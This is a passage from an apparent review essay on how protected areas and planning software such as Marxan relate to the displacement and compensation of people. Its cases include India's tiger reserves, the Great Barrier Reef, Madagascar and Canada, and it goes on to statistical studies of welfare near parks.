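In practice, the word "inviolate" has often mattered more than the conditions. States designated many of the core areas within a few weeks at the end of 2007, shortly before the Forest Rights Act took effect. The Act recognises the rights of people who live in forests, but Kashwan's *To conserve tropical forests and wildlife, protect the rights of people*, in The Conversation, describes how officials actively undermined its enforcement. In June 2024 the Authority told state governments that 591 villages with 64,801 families remained in the cores, compared with 25,007 families already relocated, and asked them to prioritise relocation. Officials who measure progress this way count each remaining family as a shortfall against the plan, whether or not that family has harmed a tiger.

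The simulations modeled tigers and did not select land, so planning software did not recommend these removals. The same sequence could still happen with a planning program. A modeler calculates an area for a species without representing people, an agency adopts that area as a rule, and residents then appear in the official figures only as exceptions.

From 2008 the scheme offered each family 1 million rupees, or resettlement with a house and about two hectares of land. The government raised the amount to 1.5 million rupees, about $20,000, in 2021. Results have varied. The state moved 419 families out of Karnataka's Bhadra reserve in 2001 and 2002, and the ecologist Krithi Karanth found that most were satisfied with their new farmland and services. Scroll.in's *Over 13,000 families living in 26 'protected areas' displaced* covers removals between 1999 and 2019. In almost all the places studied,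 local people reported violence, false criminal cases or charges for petty offences such as grazing animals and collecting firewood.

The benefit to nature also varies. In the Biligiri Rangaswamy Temple hills, also in Karnataka, the government barred the Soliga people from managing the forest as they had before. Tauli-Corpuz and colleagues report that weeds, especially the shrub lantana, then invaded the reserve, and that some conservationists opposed letting people in even to remove the weeds.

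### What compensation leaves out

The Indian payment is the same for a family with a large herd and a family that owns little but gathers most of its food from the forest. Like most compensation, it mainly replaces what officials can list and value, such as a house or a field. The sociologist Michael Cernea's broader list, which Brockington and Igoe recommend for conservation cases, covers eight ways resettlement can make people poorer: loss of land, jobs, homes, social standing, reliable food, health, shared resources such as forests and water, and the ties that hold a community together.

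A new house addresses only one of these, and farmland may address two or three. The rest can go unaddressed, as happened at Royal Chitwan in Nepal. Between 1994 and 1999 the government moved 2,000 people, mostly Tharu, out of an enclave in the park. Researchers interviewed them both before and after the move, which is rare. They found that people had expected the move to improve their lives but ended up on poor soil, three hours from water and without access to a forest. An inventory of houses and fields at the old site would not have recorded how close the water was.

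Livestock losses continue long after a removal. When Tanzania cleared the Mkomazi Game Reserve in the late 1980s, herders lost pasture that had supported tens of thousands of animals. Brockington used 20 years of market records to show that one cattle market collapsed and that herders began selling a much higher proportion of their female animals. Selling cows brings in cash now but leaves a family with fewer calves later, so its recorded income can rise while it becomes poorer. Some husbands also tried to shift the losses to their wives by using the women's separate earnings for costs the men would normally have paid. A payment to the head of a household could easily fail to compensate the wives.

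Valuing shared land is difficult even when a government is willing to compensate people for it. A study in Vanuatu found that commercial and subsistence valuations of the same land differed, which made it hard to settle on adequate compensation. Another in Madagascar estimated that farmers who lost access to a forest would lose 18–19% of their farm income. Brockington and Igoe doubt that study's assumption that the farmers worked to maximize profit. Neither calculation would cover the loss of a burial ground or a sacred site.

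Economic displacement often brings no payment because no official has moved anyone. The Maasai who lost grazing in the Ngorongoro craters, for example, kept their houses. Courts can recognize more kinds of harm, and the African Court awarded the Ogiek more for moral harm than for material loss. But the total award was small, and only returning the land could have restored the forest, the beehives and the places of worship together.

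### Conflicts leave records, agreements often do not

These four cases became well known because they went badly, and people with reason to complain produced much of the evidence. Part of the University of Arizona's *Human rights violations database*, for instance, collects allegations, petitions and press reports, including accounts of house burnings and shootings of Maasai around a private nature refuge in Tanzania. The United Nations' *Protected areas and indigenous peoples’ rights* drew on written submissions, academic visits and a consultation with Indigenous participants. These methods are good for finding abuses but not for measuring how common they are, because communities that agree on a boundary with a park agency don't file petitions about it.

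Researchers have documented some agreements. In South Africa, communities evicted under apartheid have been able to reclaim land inside protected areas. In all eight successful claims that Brockington and Igoe cite, the communities leased the land to the conservation authorities and took a share of the benefits. Unlike the Batwa and the Ogiek, these communities had legal title before they negotiated.

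The record also omits evictions. Brockington and Igoe believe that governments carried out many more before 1980 than anyone has reported, and they suspect large gaps for the former Soviet Union. Evictions leave few documents when the people removed have no lawyer, journalist or visiting researcher. These omissions make conservation look better than it is, while the missing agreements have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the cases alone which error is larger.

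A better estimate would start from a list of protected areas chosen without regard to their history and establish what happened at each. The study of 34 Congo Basin parks comes closer to this than most. It found displacement at 26 of them, or 76%, which is too high a share to dismiss as a few notorious cases. Applying that rate to South America would be a mistake, because Brockington and Igoe found few reports of eviction there and think the practice may really have been rare. The figure of 184 places out of 100,000 also doesn't show that evictions occurred at only 0.2% of the world's protected areas, because nobody had looked for them at most of the others.

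## What happened when software-based plans were carried out

Court files and eviction reports describe people who have lost land, but they rarely record how officials chose the boundary. To learn what a planning program contributed, a researcher has to start from its output and follow the plan to the people who lived or worked in the selected places. Few governments have left enough documents for that, but the 2004 rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef left one of the fullest sets.

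### What Marxan decided on the Great Barrier Reef

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park covers about 344,400 square kilometres, nearly the area of Japan. Before the rezoning, 4.5% of it lay in no-take zones, where people may visit but not fish or collect. The new plan raised the share to 33.3%, so the no-take area grew from about 15,500 to about 115,000 square kilometres.

On the Marxan website, the program's developers call it "the analytic engine" behind the rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. *Ensuring effective and transformative policy reform* (Day, 2020) describes a smaller role for Marxan. Day directed the rezoning for the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, the federal agency that runs the park, and later interviewed politicians, planners, scientists and fishers for a doctoral thesis about it. Day's account is an insider's, but it includes plenty that reflects badly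 on the process.

Scientists began the work by mapping 70 bioregions, areas with similar habitats and species. They had about 60 datasets, many of them patchy, and some of the scientists were reluctant to draw any lines. Agency staff persuaded them by pointing out that the staff, who knew much less, would otherwise have to do it.

A scientific committee then advised putting at least 20% of each bioregion into no-take zones, a number that also came from judgment. Russell Reichelt, then head of the Australian Institute of Marine Science, reviewed the committee's figures in 2001 and found them "extremely weak in a scientific sense". Reichelt still thought them supportable, because experts had proposed them and protecting more of the reef gave more insurance against damage.

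Planners used Marxan only after this. They gave it goals adapted from the committee's advice and ran it many times, often overnight because computers were slow then. They chose one of its solutions as the basis for a network and had to adjust it by hand, because the park had seven kinds of zone and Marxan could not yet readily handle several zones or separate costs for separate fisheries.

Marxan gave the planners a starting network, but it did not set the 20% minimum, draw the bioregions or fix the final borders. The starting network probably mattered, because once a reef is on the working map, someone has to give a reason to take it off. But Day's interviews suggest that politics influenced the outcome most, and that science influenced it less than many scientists assume.

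### How fishers changed the map

The planners wanted to avoid closing valuable fishing grounds, but at first they had little information about where those were. Commercial logbooks recorded catches in squares about 54 kilometres wide, far too large to distinguish a trawling ground from the unfished seabed next to it.

About halfway through the rezoning, Queensland's fisheries managers agreed to share satellite tracking data from trawlers. Planners laid the tracks over their draft and found that it would close several heavily trawled areas. They moved many of the boundaries and still met most of the scientific committee's principles. Some trawled areas stayed closed because planners needed them to represent a bioregion.

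Better data thus helped planners spare some people a loss with little harm to conservation. But only trawlers carried the trackers, and the record covered just two years. For most people who fished with lines or nets, the planners still relied on the coarse logbook squares, although a few fishers gave them exact positions in confidence.

The public also sent more than 10,000 comments before the draft plan and about 21,500 on it. The authority made 94 changes between the draft and the final plan, 66 of them for fishing interests and 28 for tourism and conservation. Off Gladstone, for example, it moved a no-take zone south to avoid spanner crab and trawling grounds. In *Effective public participation is fundamental for marine conservation* (2017), Day concludes that public participation significantly influenced the final zoning.

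Many fishers were dissatisfied. Some believed that the authority had used the locations they reported to close their favourite places. The authority denied this, but it did not publish its reasons for the final changes until November 2005, almost two years after the plan went to Parliament. Until then, fishers could not check whether the planners had treated everyone fairly.

Other groups won concessions without relying on the public process. Just before the minister presented the plan to Parliament, the Queensland Seafood Industry Association asked for changes in twelve areas. An official involved recalled that the authority "basically conceded on seven and a half". Game fishers, some of whom had friends in high office, got large offshore zones where they could still troll for marlin. John Tanzer, a senior executive at the authority, told Day that commercial fishing was arguably more influential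 than recreational fishing or tourism, although it mattered much less to the economy.

Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples with ancestral ties to the reef, had a weaker formal position than their history there would suggest. The planners had data on native title claims. One of the authority's four board members represented Aboriginal communities, and an Aboriginal council had a seat on the committee advising on social and cultural matters. But the authority signed its first agreement with Traditional Owners on their use of marine resources only in December 2005, well after the new zones took effect.

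### Why the compensation grew to A$250 million

The rezoning caused economic displacement by closing places where people had fished. The authority estimated the loss at A$2.8 million a year, the net value of the fish that boats had caught in the newly closed areas. The government made no official offer of compensation while it was drawing up the plan. After Parliament approved the zones, it introduced a Structural Adjustment Package, which was initially budgeted at A$10 million and ended up costing about A$250 million.

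The lost catch alone does not easily explain the difference. At 5% interest, A$56 million would earn A$2.8 million a year indefinitely. Macintosh, Bonyhady and Wilkinson (2010), in *Dealing with interests displaced by marine protected areas*, call the spending "enormous and disproportionate" to what they consider relatively minor effects on commercial and recreational fishing.

The government kept changing who could claim and how much they could claim. The fishing industry had lobbied to keep the authority out of the negotiations, so an office in Canberra, more than 1,500 kilometres away, ran the program with much less local knowledge. Ministers told officials to widen the program, partly to win favour in affected towns, and extended the closing dates.

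In February 2006 the government removed a A$500,000 limit on grants for restructuring a business. According to its statement, reproduced in Pick-upau's *Australian Government Remove Caps on Restructuring Assistance* (2006), a few large businesses needed more because of exceptional circumstances. By May the government had allocated about A$87 million and approved more than A$64 million in grants to over 600 fishers and related businesses, according to a later statement also reproduced by Pick-upau.

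A review for the government found that the lack of a firm limit and clear rules had invited special pleading and cost overruns. One fisher told Day that the industry had tried to make the package cost "absolutely as much as possible", so that no government would try such a rezoning again. Other interviewees said claimants could more or less assess their own losses, and there were rumours of payments to people who didn't fish on the reef.

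Fishers reasonably complained, though, that the first estimate counted only the value of fish in the closed areas, when a closure also affects the people who process the catch, sell bait and repair boats. Many also said that a total for the whole reef hid severe losses in particular towns. Some of the growth in spending may therefore have corrected an estimate that was too low, but the available accounts don't show how much.

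The payments influenced later decisions. When Australia planned new marine reserves, the government set aside A$100 million for displaced fishers. In *Marine Reserves Reality Check*, Hoisington (2012) considered this generous and argued that the reef package, which "blew out to $250 million", should not be used as a model. One of Day's interviewees believed the package had damaged the prospects of protected areas for decades.

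The costs that planners entered into Marxan included none of this spending. A cost layer built from catch data can estimate how much catch fishers will lose, but what a government pays depends on who can claim, who can prove a loss and who has a minister's attention.

### Madagascar's new protected areas

Farmers at the edge of Madagascar's eastern rainforest had much less influence. In 2003 President Marc Ravalomanana promised to triple the country's protected land, from about 1.7 million to 6 million hectares, or roughly 10% of the island.

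The best-known planning analysis for this expansion is *Aligning Conservation Priorities Across Taxa in Madagascar with High-Resolution Planning Tools*, which Claire Kremen and colleagues published in *Science* in 2008. They used Zonation to rank the whole island in cells of about one square kilometre, with data on 2,315 species of lemurs, frogs, geckos, butterflies, ants and plants. They found that the best places for one group often served the others poorly, so a planner who chose land only for lemurs could miss many ants and plants. They then used all six groups to map where new reserves would do the most good. The ranking was based on how much species would gain from protection and did not account for what farmers stood to lose.

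This map can't have been the original reason for protecting the Ankeniheny-Zahamena Corridor, a belt of rainforest of about 370,000 hectares. Much of the evidence of hardship that researchers later found in the eastern forests comes from this corridor. The government gave it temporary protection in December 2005, more than two years before the *Science* paper appeared, and made that protection permanent in 2015. The analysis may have influenced later choices.

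Many families around the corridor grow rice by cutting and burning a patch of forest, farming it for a few seasons and then leaving it to recover. The new rules barred them from clearing more forest, so they kept their homes but lost the land they would have farmed next. A plan that ranks land only by its species would not count that loss.

Mahesh Poudyal and colleagues estimated this loss in *Who bears the cost of forest conservation?* (2018). They asked 453 households to choose between hypothetical packages that combined different forest rules with different amounts of aid. From these choices, they calculated how much aid a household would need to accept strict protection. The median was $2,375, as a single sum covering all future losses.

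Spread over the years, that came to between 27% and 84% of annual income for a median-income household, and a larger share for poorer ones. The range is wide because the yearly figure depends on the discount rate applied to future losses. For example, $2,375 is equivalent to a permanent yearly payment of about $119 at a 5% rate and $356 at 15%.

The questions were hypothetical, so some people may have asked for more than they would have accepted, hoping for a better offer. But Poudyal and colleagues chose cautious assumptions, and even their lowest estimate is more than a quarter of a family's income.

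### How assessors missed more than half the households

The World Bank helped fund the corridor, and its rules required the organisers to identify people who would lose income and compensate them. The compensation came as small development projects, such as support for farming or raising animals.

In an earlier study, *Can REDD+ social safeguards reach the 'right' people?* (2016), Poudyal and colleagues compared households that the assessors had identified as eligible with others nearby. (REDD+ is a scheme for paying countries to keep forests standing.) The assessors were more likely to find households with local political power, enough food and homes that were easy to reach, and many of the people likely to lose most got nothing.

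Distance was part of the problem, because the assessors lacked good information about where people lived and news of the scheme often did not reach remote hamlets. The assessors also relied on local forest associations that didn't represent everyone. The families who depended most on clearing forest had a good reason to keep quiet, because claiming compensation would have meant telling officials about an illegal activity that the government punished.

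By 2018 Poudyal and colleagues estimated that the project had compensated fewer than half of the eligible households and had missed at least 3,020 households. They also asked 62 recipients what the help had been worth to them two years later. They compared those answers and the money spent with the losses, and concluded that nobody had been fully compensated. Rina Mandimbiniaina, one of the researchers, explained in Pacific Standard's *Measuring the Cost of Conservation* that poor people near the forest have hardly any other way to earn a living.

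The 2016 study suggests compensating every household in an affected community when most will lose something and it is difficult to identify which ones. This would give some money to people who lost little, but it would spare families from having to admit to a crime and save the cost of deciding who deserves help. A planner using software faces the same choice, since a map of "affected households" built from official interviews would have repeated the assessors' omissions.

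Australia's reef fishers persuaded their government to pay far more than the first estimate of their losses, but most of the Malagasy farmers received nothing, even though an international rule supported compensating them.

### Shared authority on Canada's Northern Shelf

In Australia and Madagascar, the government made the decisions, though people who used the land or water could comment on them or claim payments. On the northern coast of British Columbia, First Nations helped make the decisions.

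The Northern Shelf covers about 100,000 square kilometres of sea between northern Vancouver Island and Alaska. In February 2023, after more than a decade of work, 15 First Nations, Canada and British Columbia jointly endorsed a plan for a network of marine protected areas there. The Government of Canada's *Marine Protected Area Network partners endorse plan* (2023) calls it a model of collaborative governance.

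The First Nations had a say well before the endorsement. According to Coastal First Nations, an alliance that helped lead the planning, the network's official goals include conserving traditional use and cultural heritage and contributing to the stability of coastal communities. If a team asks a program only for the cheapest way to protect species, the resulting plan doesn't have to meet goals like these.

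First Nations also had their own experts in the technical work, which used Marxan to explore possible networks. Robb, McDougall and colleagues (2024) tested that work in *Sensitivity Analyses to Support Marine Protected Area Network Development*. Their team included people from Fisheries and Oceans Canada and Coastal First Nations. A community with its own analyst can rerun the program without a particular site and see how the plan changes, so it does not have to take the government's word that the site is essential.

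Finally, the First Nations could endorse the result or refuse to. The *Northern Shelf Bioregion MPA Network Action Plan* (MPA Network BC Northern Shelf Initiative, 2023) calls them "Governance Partners", alongside the two governments, and deals with stakeholders in a separate chapter. This distinction between partners and stakeholders is the main difference from consultation like that on the Great Barrier Reef, where the authority read all the submissions and decided which to act on. If the First Nations had rejected the Northern Shelf plan, it would have lacked the joint endorsement that gave it its standing.

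Some nations did not wait for the joint plan. The Mamalilikulla First Nation declared a protected area around Hoeya Sound in November 2021, and Canada created a marine refuge there in February 2023. In June 2022 the Kitasoo Xai'xais declared their own marine protected area in Kitasu Bay. Both nations acted under their own laws, so planners could not have removed their authority by changing a file.

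MPA Network BC Northern Shelf Initiative states that nobody may use the plan as evidence for or against Aboriginal rights or title. The plan is also a blueprint, so each new protected area needs its own legal steps. CJNY FM, a local radio station, reports that the network would cover about a third of the region and that existing protected areas make up over half of the network. The planners were therefore choosing at most about 17,000 square kilometres of new sites.

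Money came later and in a different form from Australia's. In 2024 Canada, British Columbia and private donors committed about C$335 million to support First Nations' conservation work and coastal economies. It is too early to judge whether households are better off, or what the network will cost commercial fishers, who took part as stakeholders and could not veto it. Sharing authority with First Nations protects those nations, but it doesn't automatically protect other people who depend on the sea, or families within those nations who disagree with their leaders.

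### Brazil's priority map and the land it described

A plan can also have no effect on the land. In 2004 Brazil's government adopted a national list of priority areas for conservation, sustainable use and the sharing of benefits from biodiversity. The government intended the list to guide investment, but listing a place did not by itself stop anyone from building there.

Simeão, Garcia and Teixeira-Júnior (2026, *AMBIO*) used satellite-based maps to track five types of land use from 2004 to 2024 in coastal municipalities of the Atlantic Forest. They compared areas of high, very high and extremely high conservation priority. Urban land expanded at every priority level. Areas of extremely high priority had a net loss of natural vegetation and the most change in land cover.

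The study's explanation is that setting priorities does little to change land use unless governments back it with enforceable rules. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Planners often give a place high priority because it is already under threat, so losses there would probably be faster even if the list helped somewhat. Comparing the three levels can't show what would have happened without the list.

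The case is also a weak test of software because Brazil's specialists had identified the 2004 areas largely in workshops. The government adopted more systematic methods in later revisions. Simeão and colleagues did not measure what happened to people. A new suburb in a priority area might have housed families who needed homes or pushed out fishers who had lived there for generations, and a land-cover map would look the same in either case.

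### Whether software has led to the removal of residents

No known published case has documents linking a program's selection of a site to an official decision and then to the removal of the people who lived there.

A removal that software influenced could easily have gone unrecorded, so a lack of documented cases offers only limited reassurance. The reviews of planning studies found that few researchers evaluate what happens after a plan is made. Eviction reports usually name a ministry and a park. The analyst's files may be kept in an office in the capital, and the people who lost their land may never hear that a program was involved.

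Many plans never led to any action, and the removals of the Batwa, the Ogiek and others have adequate explanations that don't involve software, so the lack of reports is not a sign of hidden harm either.

The Great Barrier Reef is the closest documented case, and the displacement there was economic. Marxan's output was the starting point for a map that closed fishing grounds, which cost some fishers income. But planners and politicians changed the map so much that a particular closure could have come from Marxan, a planner's adjustment or a late bargain. Identifying the source would require comparing Marxan's original output with the final boundary at that place.

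Mongolia may be a good place to look for stronger evidence. According to the Marxan website, the program also played a major part in that country's national protected areas, and much of rural Mongolia is pasture for herders. A researcher could compare the planning files with the final boundaries, then ask herding families near the new areas where they grazed their animals before and after the areas were protected. The families may have lost nothing, which would be equally worth knowing.

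### Who decided and who got paid

The four cases differ in who made the decision, whose interests the planners or assessors recorded, and who received money.

| Case | Who decided | Whose interests they recorded | Who received money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Barrier Reef | The park authority proposed; the federal government and Parliament approved | Commercial and recreational fishers, tourism businesses and, with less formal power, Traditional Owners | Fishers and related businesses, about A$250 million in all |
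| Ankeniheny-Zahamena, Madagascar | The national government, with international funders and conservation organisations | Households that assessors could reach and that came forward | Fewer than half of eligible households, none of them in full |
| Northern Shelf, Canada | First Nations, Canada and British Columbia together | First Nations as partners, other users as stakeholders | First Nations, for conservation and coastal economies |
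| Brazil's 2004 priority areas | The federal government | The 2026 study measured land cover, not people | The 2026 study did not examine payments |

Compensation did not always match the size of the loss. Some reef fishers surely suffered badly, but as a group they could organise, document their catches and reach a minister. Households in the Malagasy forest could lose more than a quarter of their income each year, and the families who relied most on clearing land were the least able to make their losses known. A planner who used past compensation to estimate losses would conclude that the reef fishers needed far more protection than the forest households.

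Being mapped helped only those people whose use of land or water officials were willing to respect. Satellite tracks helped trawler operators keep their fishing grounds because the authority wanted to avoid closing them. An equally precise map of illegal rice fields might have helped Malagasy families claim compensation, but it might also have helped forest guards find them. People whose land use is illegal would reasonably want to know who will control the data before they agree to be mapped.

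Authority over a decision protects people better than good data does, because they can reject a plan that records their losses correctly but would impose them anyway. Canada is the only one of the four cases where Indigenous peoples formally shared that authority. But the First Nations had asserted their rights for decades, in court and on the water, before the planning began. The network's planners recognised a power that already existed, and planners elsewhere can't create that power by holding more meetings.

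### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of software

To measure the software's effect, one would need to know what the government would have done without it. If a program selects an inhabited valley and the government later makes it a park, the program may have caused the decision, or the valley may hold the last forest in the region and any competent planner would have chosen it.

On the Great Barrier Reef, Marxan arrived together with a new map of bioregions, the 20% minimum, a committed minister and a large campaign for public comments. The 20% minimum alone would have required a big increase in no-take area, even if planners had drawn every zone by hand. Marxan could still have changed which reefs they closed, and therefore which fishers lost out, but the size of the increase is poor evidence of its influence.

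Comparing the countries doesn't show why people fared better in one place than in another, because there are only four cases and almost any difference between them could be the reason. Australia is much richer than Madagascar. Two of the plans cover the sea, where people fish but don't build houses. Canada's partners had legal and political claims that farmers in the corridor lacked, and Brazil's list had no rules to enforce.

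The cases are also not a random sample, because most plans have neither become famous nor drawn researchers. The reef is famous partly because its planners succeeded and wrote about it, and the Malagasy corridor drew researchers partly because the World Bank had promised to compensate people.

A better test would begin before anyone draws a boundary. Planners could save the program's inputs and first output, ask a second team to meet the same goals without the program, and record the reason for each later change. Researchers would survey households inside and outside the places each plan selected, before and after the government acts. If the two plans select the same villages, the software made little difference to who was at risk. If they differ, the record of changes would show whether officials kept the program's choices or replaced them.

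## Statistical studies of protected areas and human welfare

Researchers have rarely surveyed households both before and after a government creates a protected area. More often they use census or health survey data collected for another purpose to compare people near protected areas with similar people elsewhere. These studies cover far more people than the records of evictions do, and several find that protected areas leave people nearby no poorer, or even better off.

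### Why simple comparisons mislead

Protected areas tend to be on remote or infertile land, where people were often poor before the park was created. Comparing these people with the national average can therefore make it look as if the park caused their poverty. Comparing a village with its own past can make the park's effect look better than it was, because incomes have risen in many developing countries, including in places without parks.

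Suppose the poverty rate in a village beside a park falls from 75% to 60% over ten years, while the national rate ends at 40%. In a similar village with no park, poverty falls from 75% to 65%. The comparison with the national rate suggests the park raised poverty by 20 percentage points, and the before-and-after comparison suggests it cut poverty by 15. Comparing the two villages gives a more believable estimate, a cut of 5 points.

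A matching study makes that last comparison for many households at once. For each household near a park, researchers look for one far from any park that resembles it in whatever affects both where governments put parks and how people fare, such as elevation, rainfall and distance to a road. They then average the differences:

effect = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (Y<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>m(i)</sub>)

Y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome for household i, m(i) is its match, and n is the number of matched households near parks. If surveyors visited the same households twice, Y can be the change in the outcome between visits.

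If households near parks differ from their matches in some way that affects welfare but that nobody measured, the estimated effect of the park will include the effect of that difference. Researchers can't rule this out, but they can calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to account for the whole result.

*Protected areas reduced poverty in Costa Rica and Thailand* (Andam, Ferraro and colleagues, 2010) found that communities near protected areas were much poorer than the national average, so protection appeared to increase poverty. But matching these communities with similar ones elsewhere showed that protection had reduced it.

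Ferraro and Hanauer later studied why protected areas had reduced poverty in Costa Rica. According to Mongabay's *Economists find that protected areas reduce poverty in Costa Rica* (2014), they attributed nearly two-thirds of the reduction to tourism. The parks also slowed deforestation and helped forest regrow, but on average these changes did not affect poverty. A government whose parks attract few visitors therefore shouldn't expect the same benefit.

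### Gains near parks that tourists visit

Few rigorous studies measure how protected areas affect human welfare. *Evaluating the impacts of protected areas on human well-being* (Naidoo, Gerkey and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 1,043 studies of conservation and well-being. Only 8% of the studies that examined material living standards, and 1% of those that examined health, used rigorous quantitative methods.

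Naidoo and colleagues made a much larger comparison using household surveys from 34 developing countries. After matching, they had about 60,000 households and 87,000 young children, roughly a third of them within 10 kilometres of one of 603 protected areas. They compared a wealth score based on household possessions, whether that score fell below $1,000, children's height for their age, and whether a child was stunted, meaning far below the healthy height.

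The estimated effect depended on the kind of protected area. "Multiple-use" areas allow some use of natural resources, while strict ones mostly don't.

| Protected area within 10 km | Wealth score | Chance of being poor | Height for age | Chance of stunting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict, with tourism | +16.7% | −16.1% | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Multiple-use, with tourism | +20.1% | −25.7% | +9.8% | −13.4% |
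| Multiple-use, no recorded tourism | No clear gain | −8.8% | No clear gain | No clear gain |

The study found no evidence of harm from any kind of protected area. But only about 15% of the areas had recorded tourism, so most of the gains came from a minority of parks.

The results also depended on the distance used to define a neighbour. When Naidoo and colleagues counted everyone within 20 kilometres, only the gain in wealth remained clear. At 5 kilometres, the gains in wealth were larger, but the gains in children's growth were no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because the sample was smaller.

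Most of the data came from a single visit to each household, so the study could not track how any household's welfare changed over time. Naidoo and colleagues acknowledge that it did not measure past displacement or exclusion, or the opportunity costs of protection. They also warn that the results may not hold if governments expand protection into different kinds of places, which the 30×30 target may require.

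Mammides used coarser data, applying matching to compare poverty rates in 5,800 administrative regions across eleven countries. Regions with protected areas did not have higher poverty rates. But an administrative region can hold hundreds of thousands of people, so a village that lost its pasture would barely change the region's poverty rate.

### Losses in Ethiopia and Peru

A more recent study found substantial harm. Jago, Gizaw and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas*, used national survey data collected from the same households in 2011–2012 and 2015–2016. They matched 401 households in or near protected areas with 401 more than 20 kilometres from one, and compared how each group's circumstances had changed.

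The number of months a year in which households near protected areas had enough food fell by about one, while it barely changed for the matched households. After adjustment for remaining differences between the groups, the gap was 1.23 months (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.54). Ownership of household goods also fell near protected areas and rose in the comparison group. The variety of food eaten did not differ significantly between the groups.

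Jago and colleagues also tried 56 alternative ways of matching. The finding on food kept its direction in every version that produced a valid match, but the finding on household goods did so in only 70% of them. A hidden factor would have to be more than nine times as influential as the land's suitability for farming to make either result disappear. However, suitability for farming may itself explain little once the other factors are in the model, so a factor nine times as influential could still have only a modest effect.

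A severe drought in Ethiopia in 2015 is a plausible hidden factor, because matching households on typical rainfall would not remove its effect if it hit harder near the parks. But the parks could also plausibly have reduced people's food by limiting farmland. Strict protected areas cut the expansion of farmland by 44% compared with similar unprotected land, and less strict ones cut it by 73%. This helped conservation, but it made it harder for families that needed another field to add one.

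Results varied between parks, so a national average would be a poor prediction for any one of them. Of the 25 parks that Jago and colleagues could assess individually, 12 did better than the comparison for nature and worse for people, five did the reverse, five did better for both, and three did worse for both.

*Causal inference in conservation policy* (Paredes and Eckhardt, 2026) compares households on either side of the legal boundary of the buffer zones around Peru's parks. People may live and work in these zones under some restrictions. A household just inside the boundary should resemble one just outside it, so a sudden drop in income just inside would suggest that the restrictions caused it. This reasoning fails if officials drew the boundary to leave out prosperous towns, but Paredes and Eckhardt argue that the officials followed ecological and administrative criteria.

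The study used up to 21,395 household records from 2007 to 2023 to estimate the effects on income and spending, each in nine ways. All 18 estimates were negative, but only one income estimate and four spending estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated reductions in income ranged from 0.05 to 0.45 times the poverty line. These results suggest harm but do not establish how much.

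The survey included too few households inside the protected areas for Paredes and Eckhardt to study them. Their estimate therefore excludes the people most directly subject to a park's rules.

### Local control and forest loss

If outside control often harms people, conservation under local control might do better. *A global assessment of the social and conservation outcomes of protected areas* (Oldekop, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) analysed 171 published studies of 165 protected areas. Studies that reported good social outcomes for an area were more likely to report good conservation outcomes too. Both outcomes were more likely where local people helped manage the area and kept their livelihoods.

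Dawson and colleagues reviewed 169 publications in *The role of Indigenous peoples and local communities in effective and equitable conservation* (2021). They found that 56% of the studies of locally controlled conservation reported good results for both people and nature, compared with 16% of the studies of conservation controlled by outsiders. Their later review of 648 studies, *Is it just conservation?* (2024), distinguished several roles for local people, from exclusion to autonomy, and found better ecological results where local people were equal partners or had primary control.

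These reviews count what case studies reported, so they can't separate the effect of local control from the circumstances that made it possible. A community with strong institutions may be more likely both to win control of a forest and to look after it well. *Unveiling pervasive assumptions* (Carmenta, Bastos Lima and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that locally led conservation can perform best, but Dawson co-wrote it, so it adds little independent evidence.

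Researchers can use satellite data instead of relying on case studies. In *Reduced deforestation and degradation in Indigenous Lands pan-tropically*, Sze, Carrasco and Childs (2022) estimated forest loss from 2010 to 2018 on 3.4 million square kilometres of tropical land that Indigenous peoples traditionally own, manage, use or occupy. They compared it with loss in protected areas and on unprotected land. Sze's doctoral thesis, which used matching, reports that deforestation was 16.8–25.9% lower on Indigenous lands than on unprotected land, and damage short of clearing was 9.1–18.4% lower.

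In some regions, Indigenous lands did at least as well as state protection at reducing deforestation. In Africa, they outperformed protected areas, which did not reduce deforestation substantially, according to the University of Sheffield's *Global study reveals that Indigenous lands protect tropical forests from deforestation*. In Asia, both reduced deforestation by about 20%.

Remoteness complicates these results, because many Indigenous lands lie far from roads and markets, where few people would clear forest anyway. The same problem affects parks. Paredes and Eckhardt cite an estimate that 89.5% of strictly protected areas in Queensland would probably not have been cleared even without protection. Matching sites on distance to roads helps, but some regions may have no unprotected land that is equally remote. Matching can also miss a community's success in saving its forest by stopping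 a road, because it compares that forest only with other roadless places.

A better test would compare the same land before and after its residents gained secure rights, since its distance from a city hardly changes. Baragwanath and Bayi did something close to this in Brazil, using the dates of legal recognition and comparisons across territorial borders. They found that deforestation fell inside territories with full property rights but not inside those still waiting for them. *The entangled Indigenous, rural, and urban realities in Amazônia's governance* cites their work to support its claim that recognition is pivotal for reducing deforestation, and warns that mining and agribusiness lobbies are eroding that recognition.

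Protection that benefits forests may still come with lower incomes. *Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories* (den Braber, Oldekop and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,545 Brazilian census tracts, the smallest areas with social data, between 2000 and 2010. It reports percentages relative to matched unprotected tracts.

| Type of protection | Deforestation | Increase in average income |
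|---|---:|---:|
| Strict protected areas | 53.6% lower | 59.3% larger |
| Sustainable-use protected areas | 46.7% lower | No significant difference |
| Indigenous territories | 69.0% lower | 24.8% smaller |

Incomes rose in all three types, but the relative increase was smallest in Indigenous territories, which lost the least forest. Remoteness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the increase was also 32% smaller there than in other sparsely populated areas. The comparison doesn't establish that land rights made people poorer, because it can't show what would have happened to the same communities if ranchers had taken their land.

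### What the surveys count as welfare

Some households in Indigenous territories grow, hunt and gather most of what they need, and money income leaves out much of that. Carmenta and colleagues object more broadly to judging conservation by cash, since people may value their autonomy, social ties and customary access to land more than money. But low income still matters to a family that has to pay for medicine or school, so these objections are a reason to add other measures rather than drop income.

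Romanello, Rakotohary and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of wildlife conservation areas on human well-being*, let people choose the measures. They interviewed 594 households beside Kirindy Mitea National Park in Madagascar. Each head of household named the five things that mattered most to a good life, rated each from 0 (very bad) to 4 (very good), and divided ten pebbles among them to show their importance. The score is:

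W = Σ<sub>d</sub> (s<sub>d</sub>/4)p<sub>d</sub>

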